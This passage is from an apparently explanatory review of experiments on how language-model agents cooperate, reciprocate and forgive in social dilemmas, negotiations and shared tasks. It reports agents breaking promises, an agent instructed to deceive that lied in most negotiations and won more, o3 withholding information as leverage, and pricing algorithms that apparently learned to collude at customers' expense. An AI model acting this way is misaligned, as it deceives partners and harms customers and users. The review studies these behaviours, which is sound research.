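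Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not reason backwards from the last round. Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate is also roughly what one would expect from an agent that plays tit-for-tat to the end. Against a mixture of scripted cooperators and defectors, such an agent starts at 100% and cooperates less as the defectors begin to defect. The 57% rate therefore does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating with bad partners.

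### The same models with lasting and changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues tested more directly what helps models cooperate. In their benchmark, CoopEval, six models played four social dilemmas under several arrangements. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points.

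The prisoner's dilemma had the incentives of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2, so each player wants to name a number just below the other's. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest and a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds.

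Under repetition, the same two players stayed together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and each player saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw a record of their current partner's behavior. The simpler record showed the partner's last three rounds, and the fuller one also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Two other arrangements, mediators and contracts, changed the game itself.

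The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs replaced the others.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
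| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not run |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not run |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The trust game makes the models look more cooperative than they were. Once the investor invests, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whether the trustee shares or keeps everything, so the score measures only how often investors invested. Without the trust game, the averages for repetition and for the simpler record fall to about 0.49 and 0.21, but the arrangements stay in the same order.

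Without an arrangement to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned the least.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the score is the share of cooperative choices, so the models cooperated 77% of the time with lasting partners, but only 41% or 36% of the time when they had to rely on records of partners they had just met.

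### Why did a good record earn so little?

In theory, records could have supported as much cooperation as repeated play if each new partner had read a player's record and responded as a tit-for-tat partner would. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement they tested, if games are likely enough to continue and any limited record goes back far enough.

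The models did respond to defectors, defecting 80–100% of the time when a partner had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

The timing of the comparison may explain part of this. Players lack a history only in the first round, so a model plays partners without a history before it plays partners with one. By the second round, it may have met a defector and become less cooperative with everyone. If so, its response to a cooperative partner depended partly on what an earlier partner had done.

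Defecting too often against cooperators weakens their reason to cooperate. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the next partner cooperates by more than 1/(0.8 × 2), or about 63 percentage points. If partners cooperate with defectors 20% of the time, they must cooperate with cooperators at least 83% of the time to make cooperation worthwhile.

This incentive does not explain some of the models' reactions to changes in the arrangement. With the simpler record, they cooperated 54% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%. A longer future should make a good record more valuable. Fuller records also reduced cooperation, although they should help an agent distinguish a justified refusal from a defection, as many of the norms for judging reputation require. Cutting the record from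 three rounds to two increased cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories poorly.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Another model classified the reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, and reciprocity in none. Under repetition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash sometimes gave reciprocity as a reason.

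People also cooperate less when their partners keep changing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the open-weight models in that comparison did not show a similar drop. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. The prospect of meeting a partner again seems to have done little to increase these models' cooperation, although the averages do not show how they would have treated a persistent defector.

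### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts reduce the need to judge a partner, so they led to more cooperation than records did. A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that every player knows in advance.

Suppose a mediator in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If only one does, the other faces a defector and gets at most 0. Delegating never gives an agent less than defecting would, whatever its partner does, so the agent can safely delegate without knowing anything about its partner.

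A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 1 instead of −1, which is more than the 0 from also defecting. Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the agent can again ignore its partner's character.

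In CoopEval, the models designed these arrangements themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, all voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract. One good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did.

Mediators did less well on average, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even after a sound proposal had won. Under some contracts, by contrast, Tewolde and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5 "overly nice". In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 that each player gets if everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each gets if everyone cooperates. Claude's average varied widely between repetitions, so a single bad contract may explain much of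 its low score. Still, the result shows that even when agents don't have to judge their partners, they have to judge the terms their partners offer.

Both arrangements also depend on enforcement. The experiment guaranteed that mediators would follow their plans and players would make their payments. Agents negotiating on an ordinary website would need someone to provide that guarantee.

### What happens when users switch to better-earning models?

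Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The simulation started with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps, using the payoffs each pair or group of models had earned together.

With no supporting arrangement, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, died out. With repetition, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators or contracts it rose to 1.00. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation because each of those games mixed all the models together, which gave no separate payoff for each pairing.

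In repeated games, selection helped for the same reason that tit-for-tat players can outdo defectors once enough players use tit-for-tat. As less reliable models became rarer, the others also had fewer bad partners.

The simulation does not show that cooperation would spread from a small start. The population began with several models that already cooperated well with each other, and no model changed its behaviour. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of these arrangements.

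Selection can also act on strategies that models write themselves. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), each population had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent wrote its own one-sentence strategy. The agents then played 12 rounds of a donor game, taking turns as donor and recipient and never meeting the same partner twice. Each agent started with 10 units. A donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount.

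The donor saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and the same for one step further back. After each game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more generous over the generations, and only in three of its five runs. Agents in those three runs gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid ending up in defection, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no steady trend, and GPT-4o gave less over time.

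The strategies help explain the difference. A Claude agent from the tenth generation started by giving 62% of its units. After that, it took a weighted average of the donations in the record, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own, added 19 percentage points, and capped the result at 89%. If the other two donations in the record were 50%, it would give 89% to a recipient that had given 80% and 25% to one that had given nothing (ignoring some small adjustments in the rule).

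An agent surrounded by such donors has good reason to be generous. If everyone holds the same number of units, giving away 80% of them instead of nothing raises what the agent receives next by 2 × (89% − 25%), or 128% of that number.

A GPT-4o agent from the tenth generation started by giving 6%. Its rule was to give more if anyone in the record had given over 50%, but never more than 42%. If every agent followed this rule, nobody would give enough to trigger an increase, so the agents would treat every partner as a bad one even though their rule distinguishes good partners from bad.

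Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up with more units on average than without it. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer.

When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. This seems to conflict with CoopEval, where extra information about earlier partners reduced cooperation, but the two studies used different models and different tasks. The donor game's record contained at most three acts, and its agents had written down in advance how they would use it. In CoopEval, the models had to interpret a longer record again in each round.

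### Cooperation out of habit

An agent can seem cooperative because it has a habit that suits the game, without responding to its partners or to what is at stake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, players keep their remaining units; otherwise, they all lose them with probability p.

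Each player keeps 20 for certain if everyone gives 20, and 40(1 − p) on average if nobody gives anything. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above 1/2, and when p is 0, giving only lowers the giver's payoff.

Groups made up of a single model barely responded to the risk. Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually gave far more. Four of the five also gave when there was no risk. By contrast, in the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

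When asked separately, three of the models could usually say which choice would earn more at a given risk. Their answers changed correctly as the risk changed, but their contributions did not. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered stopped most of the giving at zero risk, but even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at low risk than at high risk.

Huynh and colleagues tested how the models responded to different partners by placing one copy of a model among five scripted players. The model's best contribution is 0 both when the five never give, because it cannot reach the target alone, and when they always give 4, because they reach the target without its help.

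| Model | Units given at zero risk | At zero risk, when told that only its own payoff matters | Units given beside players that never give | Units given beside players that always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

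All the models except Grok 4.20 responded far more to their partners than to the risk, but in different directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave twice as much to a generous group as to a selfish one, as a reciprocator would. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less to the generous group, which amounts to free-riding on it. Qwen3-235B gave the most to players that gave nothing.

Some early giving is reasonable, since the models weren't told that their partners followed scripts, and giving might have encouraged responsive partners to give too. When the partners never give, the target is out of reach after six or seven rounds, even if everyone gives the maximum from then on. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing after that point, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave another 12 and 11 units on average. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the total, so arithmetic errors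 may explain some of this late giving.

The models made the best possible contributions in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners. In all 186, the best choice was to give an equal share, which was the models' habit.

Habits that work among copies of one model can fail in groups that include a different model. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, because nearly every player gave exactly 2 per round. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which left the pool 2 units short. The other five players could not have predicted this from the record of the game, because Qwen3-235B looked like a perfect partner until the last round.

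In this game, selection did not always favour cooperative models. Players in the same group face the same outcome, so whoever gives least earns most. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% with models picked at random.

In a population of 30, where agents also compared their earnings with those of agents in other groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. An agent that causes its group to miss the target can still be the richest member of that group, but it looks less successful compared with members of groups that reached their target.

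### Negotiating in open-ended settings

Few real negotiations come with a payoff table or a list of past moves. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, which put agents into text-based stories. Workers decided whether to strike or keep earning wages, elders from two villages negotiated a defensive alliance, merchants haggled over prices, friends chose a pub, and contestants on a reality show talked before playing small social dilemmas.

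Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams could change only the software around it, such as how an agent stored memories or planned. The organisers tested the agents in new versions of the stories with unfamiliar partners. In some versions, the agent was a newcomer in an established group, and in others, copies of the agent formed the majority and dealt with a few outsiders. Most partners were open to cooperation, but some were not.

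The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. The organisers had labelled in advance which stories required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a skill that includes reacting to partners who do not cooperate.

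The contest is weak evidence of what current models can do. Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice stories than in the final test, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to those stories.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, used stronger models in a conquest game based on Risk. Each of the four players has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player may send troops to help another player and may hold one private negotiation, but no agreement is binding.

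Since only one player can win, the players' long-term interests conflict. But two players whose goals don't overlap can both gain from a truce, so a player has to work out who is worth dealing with and for how long.

O'Neill and colleagues first checked whether alliances mattered. Agents drawn from six Gemini, Grok and GPT models won 22.2% of games over 162 starting positions. When the researchers barred one agent from negotiating, it won only 12.3%. When they told it to deal with a single partner, it won 16.7%.

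The result for a single partner is weaker evidence than the result for no negotiation. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the single-partner instruction reduced the average number of negotiating partners only from 1.51 to 1.20. Agents given this instruction kept 77% of their agreements, compared with 71% for the others. That fits the idea that lasting partnerships make agents more reliable, but here their greater reliability did not make up for having fewer options.

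### Do models accept deals too easily?

O'Neill and colleagues also had 40 people play a total of 82 games, each game against three models. People won 41.5% of their games. From the same starting positions, the mixed group of models won 22.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%.

| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
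| Promises of support given per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction says people reached a deal in 73.5% of negotiations, which would make the gap wider. Either way, people walked away more often. They also seemed more inclined to make a counteroffer, but the difference from the mixed models could be due to chance. The difference from the mixed models in how often people kept agreements could also be due to chance, so people were clearly less reliable only than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

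Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted deals readily and still won as often as people did. For the mixed models, though, accepting deals readily seems to have been a weakness. When the researchers told one agent to bargain harder, it accepted fewer first offers and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling it to seek more support from opponents had the same effect on its win rate.

Telling an agent to deceive when necessary worked at least as well. It sent a deceptive message in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, and won 32.7% of its games. If the other agents had been good at spotting unreliable partners, they should have stopped dealing with it or demanded more in return.

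The design of the game made this difficult, however. Negotiations were private and players could not see attacks between others, so a player that had betrayed one partner could approach another that did not know about it. The deceptive agent also kept 62% of its agreements. It may therefore have succeeded as much because other players lacked information about its reputation as because they were gullible. The result adds to the evidence from public goods games that models make promises they do not keep, but here breaking promises helped the agent win.

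### How much can these tests show?

A common objection is that such experiments measure how a model reacts to a particular prompt. In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), GPT-3.5 cooperated in 8.7% of prisoner's dilemmas presented as business and 32.3% of those presented as sharing between friends, with the same payoffs. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the rates are reconstructed from another study's charts.

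*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found similar effects when it described one bluffing game in three ways to GPT-4o-mini and a Claude Haiku model. The wording had a large effect on bluffing, and the effect differed between the two models. The study ran only ten games for each wording, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a finding about cooperation still holds after small changes in how the prompt describes the agent and the game.

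This objection applies more strongly to overall rates of cooperation than to comparisons between partners under the same wording. If a friendlier description makes a model 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate with everyone, its responsiveness stays the same. But a description may also change the model's rates of cooperation with cooperators and defectors by different amounts, so researchers still have to test for that.

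Huynh and colleagues ran some of these checks. Removing hints about equal shares, replacing words such as "disaster" and rephrasing the rules left the average contributions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost unchanged. But without the hints, Qwen3-235B gave 34.7 units instead of 18.4, and under one rephrasing, Grok 4.20 gave 20.6 instead of 35.1. They did not repeat the scripted-partner tests with the other wordings.

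Familiarity with a game may also affect the results. Excluding the trust game, whose scores are inflated, CoopEval's models did best in the prisoner's dilemma under every arrangement except contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this may be because the game is simple or common in the training data.

Results that look human can also mislead. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on a large network. Groups of models could produce human-looking levels of cooperation overall, but individual models varied less than people did and responded differently to their neighbours' behaviour. Adding some agents that played at random brought parts of the pattern closer to the human one, but the models still made decisions differently from people.

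Newer models may behave differently again. Huynh and colleagues tested the most recent models in any of these studies, in October 2026, but they chose models that companies might deploy in large numbers, so the sample does not represent the strongest models of that time. Affonso's figures also give little basis for predicting how newer models will behave. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models but rose across Google's, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

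## When does choosiness do more harm than good?

An agent that refuses to cooperate with partners it considers bad protects itself, but it can misjudge them. If two agents both retaliate, one accident can lead to a long series of retaliations. Strict agents can also shut out newcomers and others that would have cooperated. Being selective makes little sense when the helper loses nothing by helping. And agents that cooperate well with each other may harm others by doing so.

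### How one mistake becomes a quarrel

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1 |
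| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and they swap roles every round after that. A second mistake is as likely to make things worse as better. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating, but if the other player defects by accident, both defect until a third mistake.

Stricter strategies do even worse. Grim never cooperates again after its partner's first defection, even if that defection was an accident, as *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, describes a milder strategy, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row.

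If both players use generous tit-for-tat, the quarrel ends as soon as one forgives the other. When each forgives with probability q, a mistake causes an average of 1/q rounds in which one player defects, including the round of the mistake. That is 3 rounds if q is 1/3 and 1.5 rounds if q is 2/3.

### How much can an agent forgive?

An agent that forgives too often gives its partner a reason to defect. Suppose it always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability q after a defection. In a very long game, a partner that always cooperates averages b − c per round, and one that always defects averages qb. The partner has no reason to defect as long as b − c is at least qb, which means

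q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 2/3. If the agent forgives half of all defections, its partner averages 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. At exactly 2/3, the partner gets 2 either way, so the agent should forgive slightly less often to give it a reason to cooperate. A partner that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects gets a weighted average of the two amounts, which can't exceed the larger one.

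This is the responsiveness condition for a pair that is almost certain to keep playing. The limit falls to about 0.63 in a ten-round game, because the agent cannot respond to a defection in the last round. The limit also falls when cooperation is worth less, and is 1/3 if b is 1.5.

An agent at the limit still loses an average of 7 to an unconditional defector over ten rounds, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat and 10 for an unconditional cooperator. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise finds that forgiveness does badly in a population full of exploiters.

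With a longer memory, an agent can be more lenient towards a single lapse. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied strategies that count how often the partner defected in the last n rounds. After k defections, such an agent can cooperate with probability up to

1 − (k/n) × (c/b).

An agent that remembers ten rounds can cooperate 97% of the time after one defection in those rounds, 83% after five and 67% after ten. The partner saves 1 by defecting once. For the next ten rounds, that defection lowers the partner's chance of receiving 3 by 1/30 per round, so on average the partner loses the 1 it saved.

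Learning agents don't always develop this kind of forgiveness. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), populations settled on generous tit-for-tat when agents learned at different speeds, but on unconditional defection when they all learned at the same speed. With different speeds, the faster learners soon stopped forgiving, but enough slower learners kept returning cooperation for generosity to come back later.

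### Apologies and mistaken identity

An agent that defects by accident could try to restore cooperation by apologising. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical language models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each model could apologise, and in one experiment it could also take over part of the other's penalty as compensation. Both then chose whether to cooperate in one more round.

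After a one-sided defection, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised and paid compensation, and mutual cooperation followed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 also apologised and paid compensation, but mutual cooperation did not follow. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation, so a partner could learn little from its apology. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then defected even when its partner cooperated. The models made only one further choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cooperation would last.

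Agents can also retaliate against the wrong partner. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) simulated 24 tit-for-tat players and one unconditional defector on a grid. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by c = 1 and raised its partner's by b = 3. Half the time, a player treated its current partner as it would have treated the previous one. Players that the defector had exploited therefore retaliated against innocent neighbours, who retaliated in turn, until nobody cooperated.

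When the 24 players forgave a third of defections, only those next to the defector earned less, but forgiveness also raises the defector's payoff. As mix-ups became more common, the level of forgiveness that best protected the group rose and then fell. In groups of 16 where everyone played everyone else, players that forgave a third of defections earned more than the defector only if mix-ups happened less than about 41% of the time.

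### Whom does a strict agent shut out?

A newcomer has no record, so a strict agent may refuse to play with it. If 30% of newcomers are cooperators, as in the signalling example, an agent that accepts one for a single game loses 0.1 on average. But if the pair can play ten rounds, and both the agent and the cooperative newcomers use tit-for-tat, the agent gains 20 from a cooperator and still loses only 1 to a defector. It then gains 5.3 on average, and should accept newcomers even if only one in 20 is a cooperator.

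When partners change after every game, the agent that tries out a newcomer takes the risk, and other agents benefit from the record it creates. If ten other agents could later gain 2 each from a newcomer that proved cooperative, the trial would gain them 6 in total on average, but the agent running it would still lose 0.1 on average. If every agent leaves the trial to somebody else, no newcomer gets a record.

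Agents have reason to be wary of newcomers, since a newcomer may be a defector who has started again under a new name. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes tests of the company's Claude models, notes that AI agents enter markets without a reputation to lose and that their operators can copy or repurpose them at will. A hazing period would deter such defectors, but it would also harm honest newcomers.

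Records can also be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 possible partners are defectors, and a record identifies both cooperators and defectors correctly 90% of the time. An agent that refuses everyone with a bad record turns away 9 defectors and 9 cooperators. In single games, it avoids losing 9 to the defectors but gives up 18 from the cooperators, so accepting everyone would be better. With this record, refusing partners raises the agent's payoff only if more than about 18% of them are defectors.

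The norms that work best in theory let an agent with a bad reputation repair it by helping one with a good reputation, but that works only if others still deal with the agent. If everyone relies on the same record, one error can exclude an agent completely. Using many copies of one model may have a similar effect, because the copies tend to make the same choices, and if one misjudges a partner, the others may well do the same. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name.

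Favouritism towards one's own group can exclude cooperators even when records are perfect. Suppose 80 agents belong to one group and 20 to another, and all cooperate only within their group. With random matching, members of the larger group average about 1.6 per game and members of the smaller group about 0.4, although everyone would get 2 if all agents cooperated with everyone. No agent can fix this alone, since it loses 1 by helping an outsider that will not help in return. Most of the models to which Kundu and colleagues gave similarity scores defected against any partner that seemed too different, however cooperative it might have been, so such models could cause this problem.

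Agents also have to decide whose information to trust. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. In another test, four agents had to choose an option as a group. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

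Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical in general would help with the first problem but worsen the second. But distrust is probably only part of the second problem, since people in similar experiments often fail to mention information that only they have.

### Can it help to keep defectors connected?

Whether to exclude defectors also depends on whether they might change. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, studied this with groups of 16 people playing 15 rounds on a network for real money. In each round, players chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Cooperating cost the player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. After each round, a computer planner recommended links to add or break, and the players involved decided whether to accept.

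The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one planner on simulated players whose behaviour they had fitted to human data. They compared it with three alternatives. Cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across the four conditions.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separates defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
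| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The learned planner almost always recommended links between cooperators and always recommended breaking links between defectors. Early on, it also linked many defectors to cooperators, then became more protective of cooperators towards the end. Cooperators ended up at the centre of the network with many neighbours, while defectors had only a few, nearly all of them cooperators. This avoided the isolated pairs of defectors that formed in the "unlearn loyalty" simulations.

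To check whether the conciliatory approach explained the result, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple planner that imitated it. This planner recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector only 4.8% of the time in round 1, but 72.2% of the time by the last round. It worked about as well as the learned planner. Cooperation fell under another planner that created about as many links but ignored how people had played, and it fell even faster under one that connected as many people as possible. The extra links alone therefore did not produce the cooperation.

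Incentives do not explain it either, because defectors earned more on average than cooperators under the learned planner. McKee and colleagues suggest that people may have acted out of a sense of fairness or a wish to conform. A reinforcement-learning agent that cares only about its own payoff has neither motive, so the same approach might just give it cooperators to exploit.

Separating defectors can also raise cooperation among people. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee and colleagues modelled their separating planner on this work, but the final cooperation rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable because Shirado and Christakis's bots also played the game.

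### When helping costs nothing

If c is 0, the limit on forgiveness, 1 − c/b, rises to 1. A partner then saves nothing by refusing to help, so an agent that always helps does not reward refusal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models help freely in this situation.

Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send information for free, and the sender kept its own copy. The prompt told them to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, sending everything others requested and submitting each finished task.

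The researchers automated either the requests or the replies to separate unwillingness from incompetence. They also tried three remedies: spelling out the simple program's three rules in the prompt, giving the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared, and hiding how much the other agents had earned. The first three columns of numbers show tasks completed as a share of the program's total, and the last three show the change from the model's normal result.

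| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit rules | Bonus | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% | −15% |
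| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% | +4% |

The evidence that a model deliberately withheld help is strongest for o3. It performed almost perfectly when the system sent information on its behalf, and 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. None of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. One of o3's notes described a plan to wait for replies before sending anything, which would leave every agent without information if they all did it.

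Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as a model that withheld help, but the evidence is weaker. In normal play, it sent nearly as many pieces of information as others requested, and its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding. Automating its requests cut its output by two thirds, partly because it then submitted fewer of the tasks it could have finished. It may have had trouble with the number of automatic requests.

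The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the simple program's. Explicit rules helped every model and doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding earnings had mixed effects, which may not be due to less rivalry, because doing so also removed the agents' earlier private notes. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily.

### Who benefits when agents cooperate?

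In the donation game, cooperation affects only the players, but sellers in a market can cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues use the term "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

Suppose two sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 16. If both charge 16, they split the customers equally and earn 300 each. If one drops its price to 15, it gets all the customers and earns 500. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards 10 and neither earns much. For the sellers, this is a social dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. If undercutting once ends all later profits, each does better by charging 16 as long as the chance of another round is above 40%. Together, the customers then pay 600 more per round than at a price of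 10.

Tit-for-tat, or any other strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile, can keep a collusive price stable. German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude.

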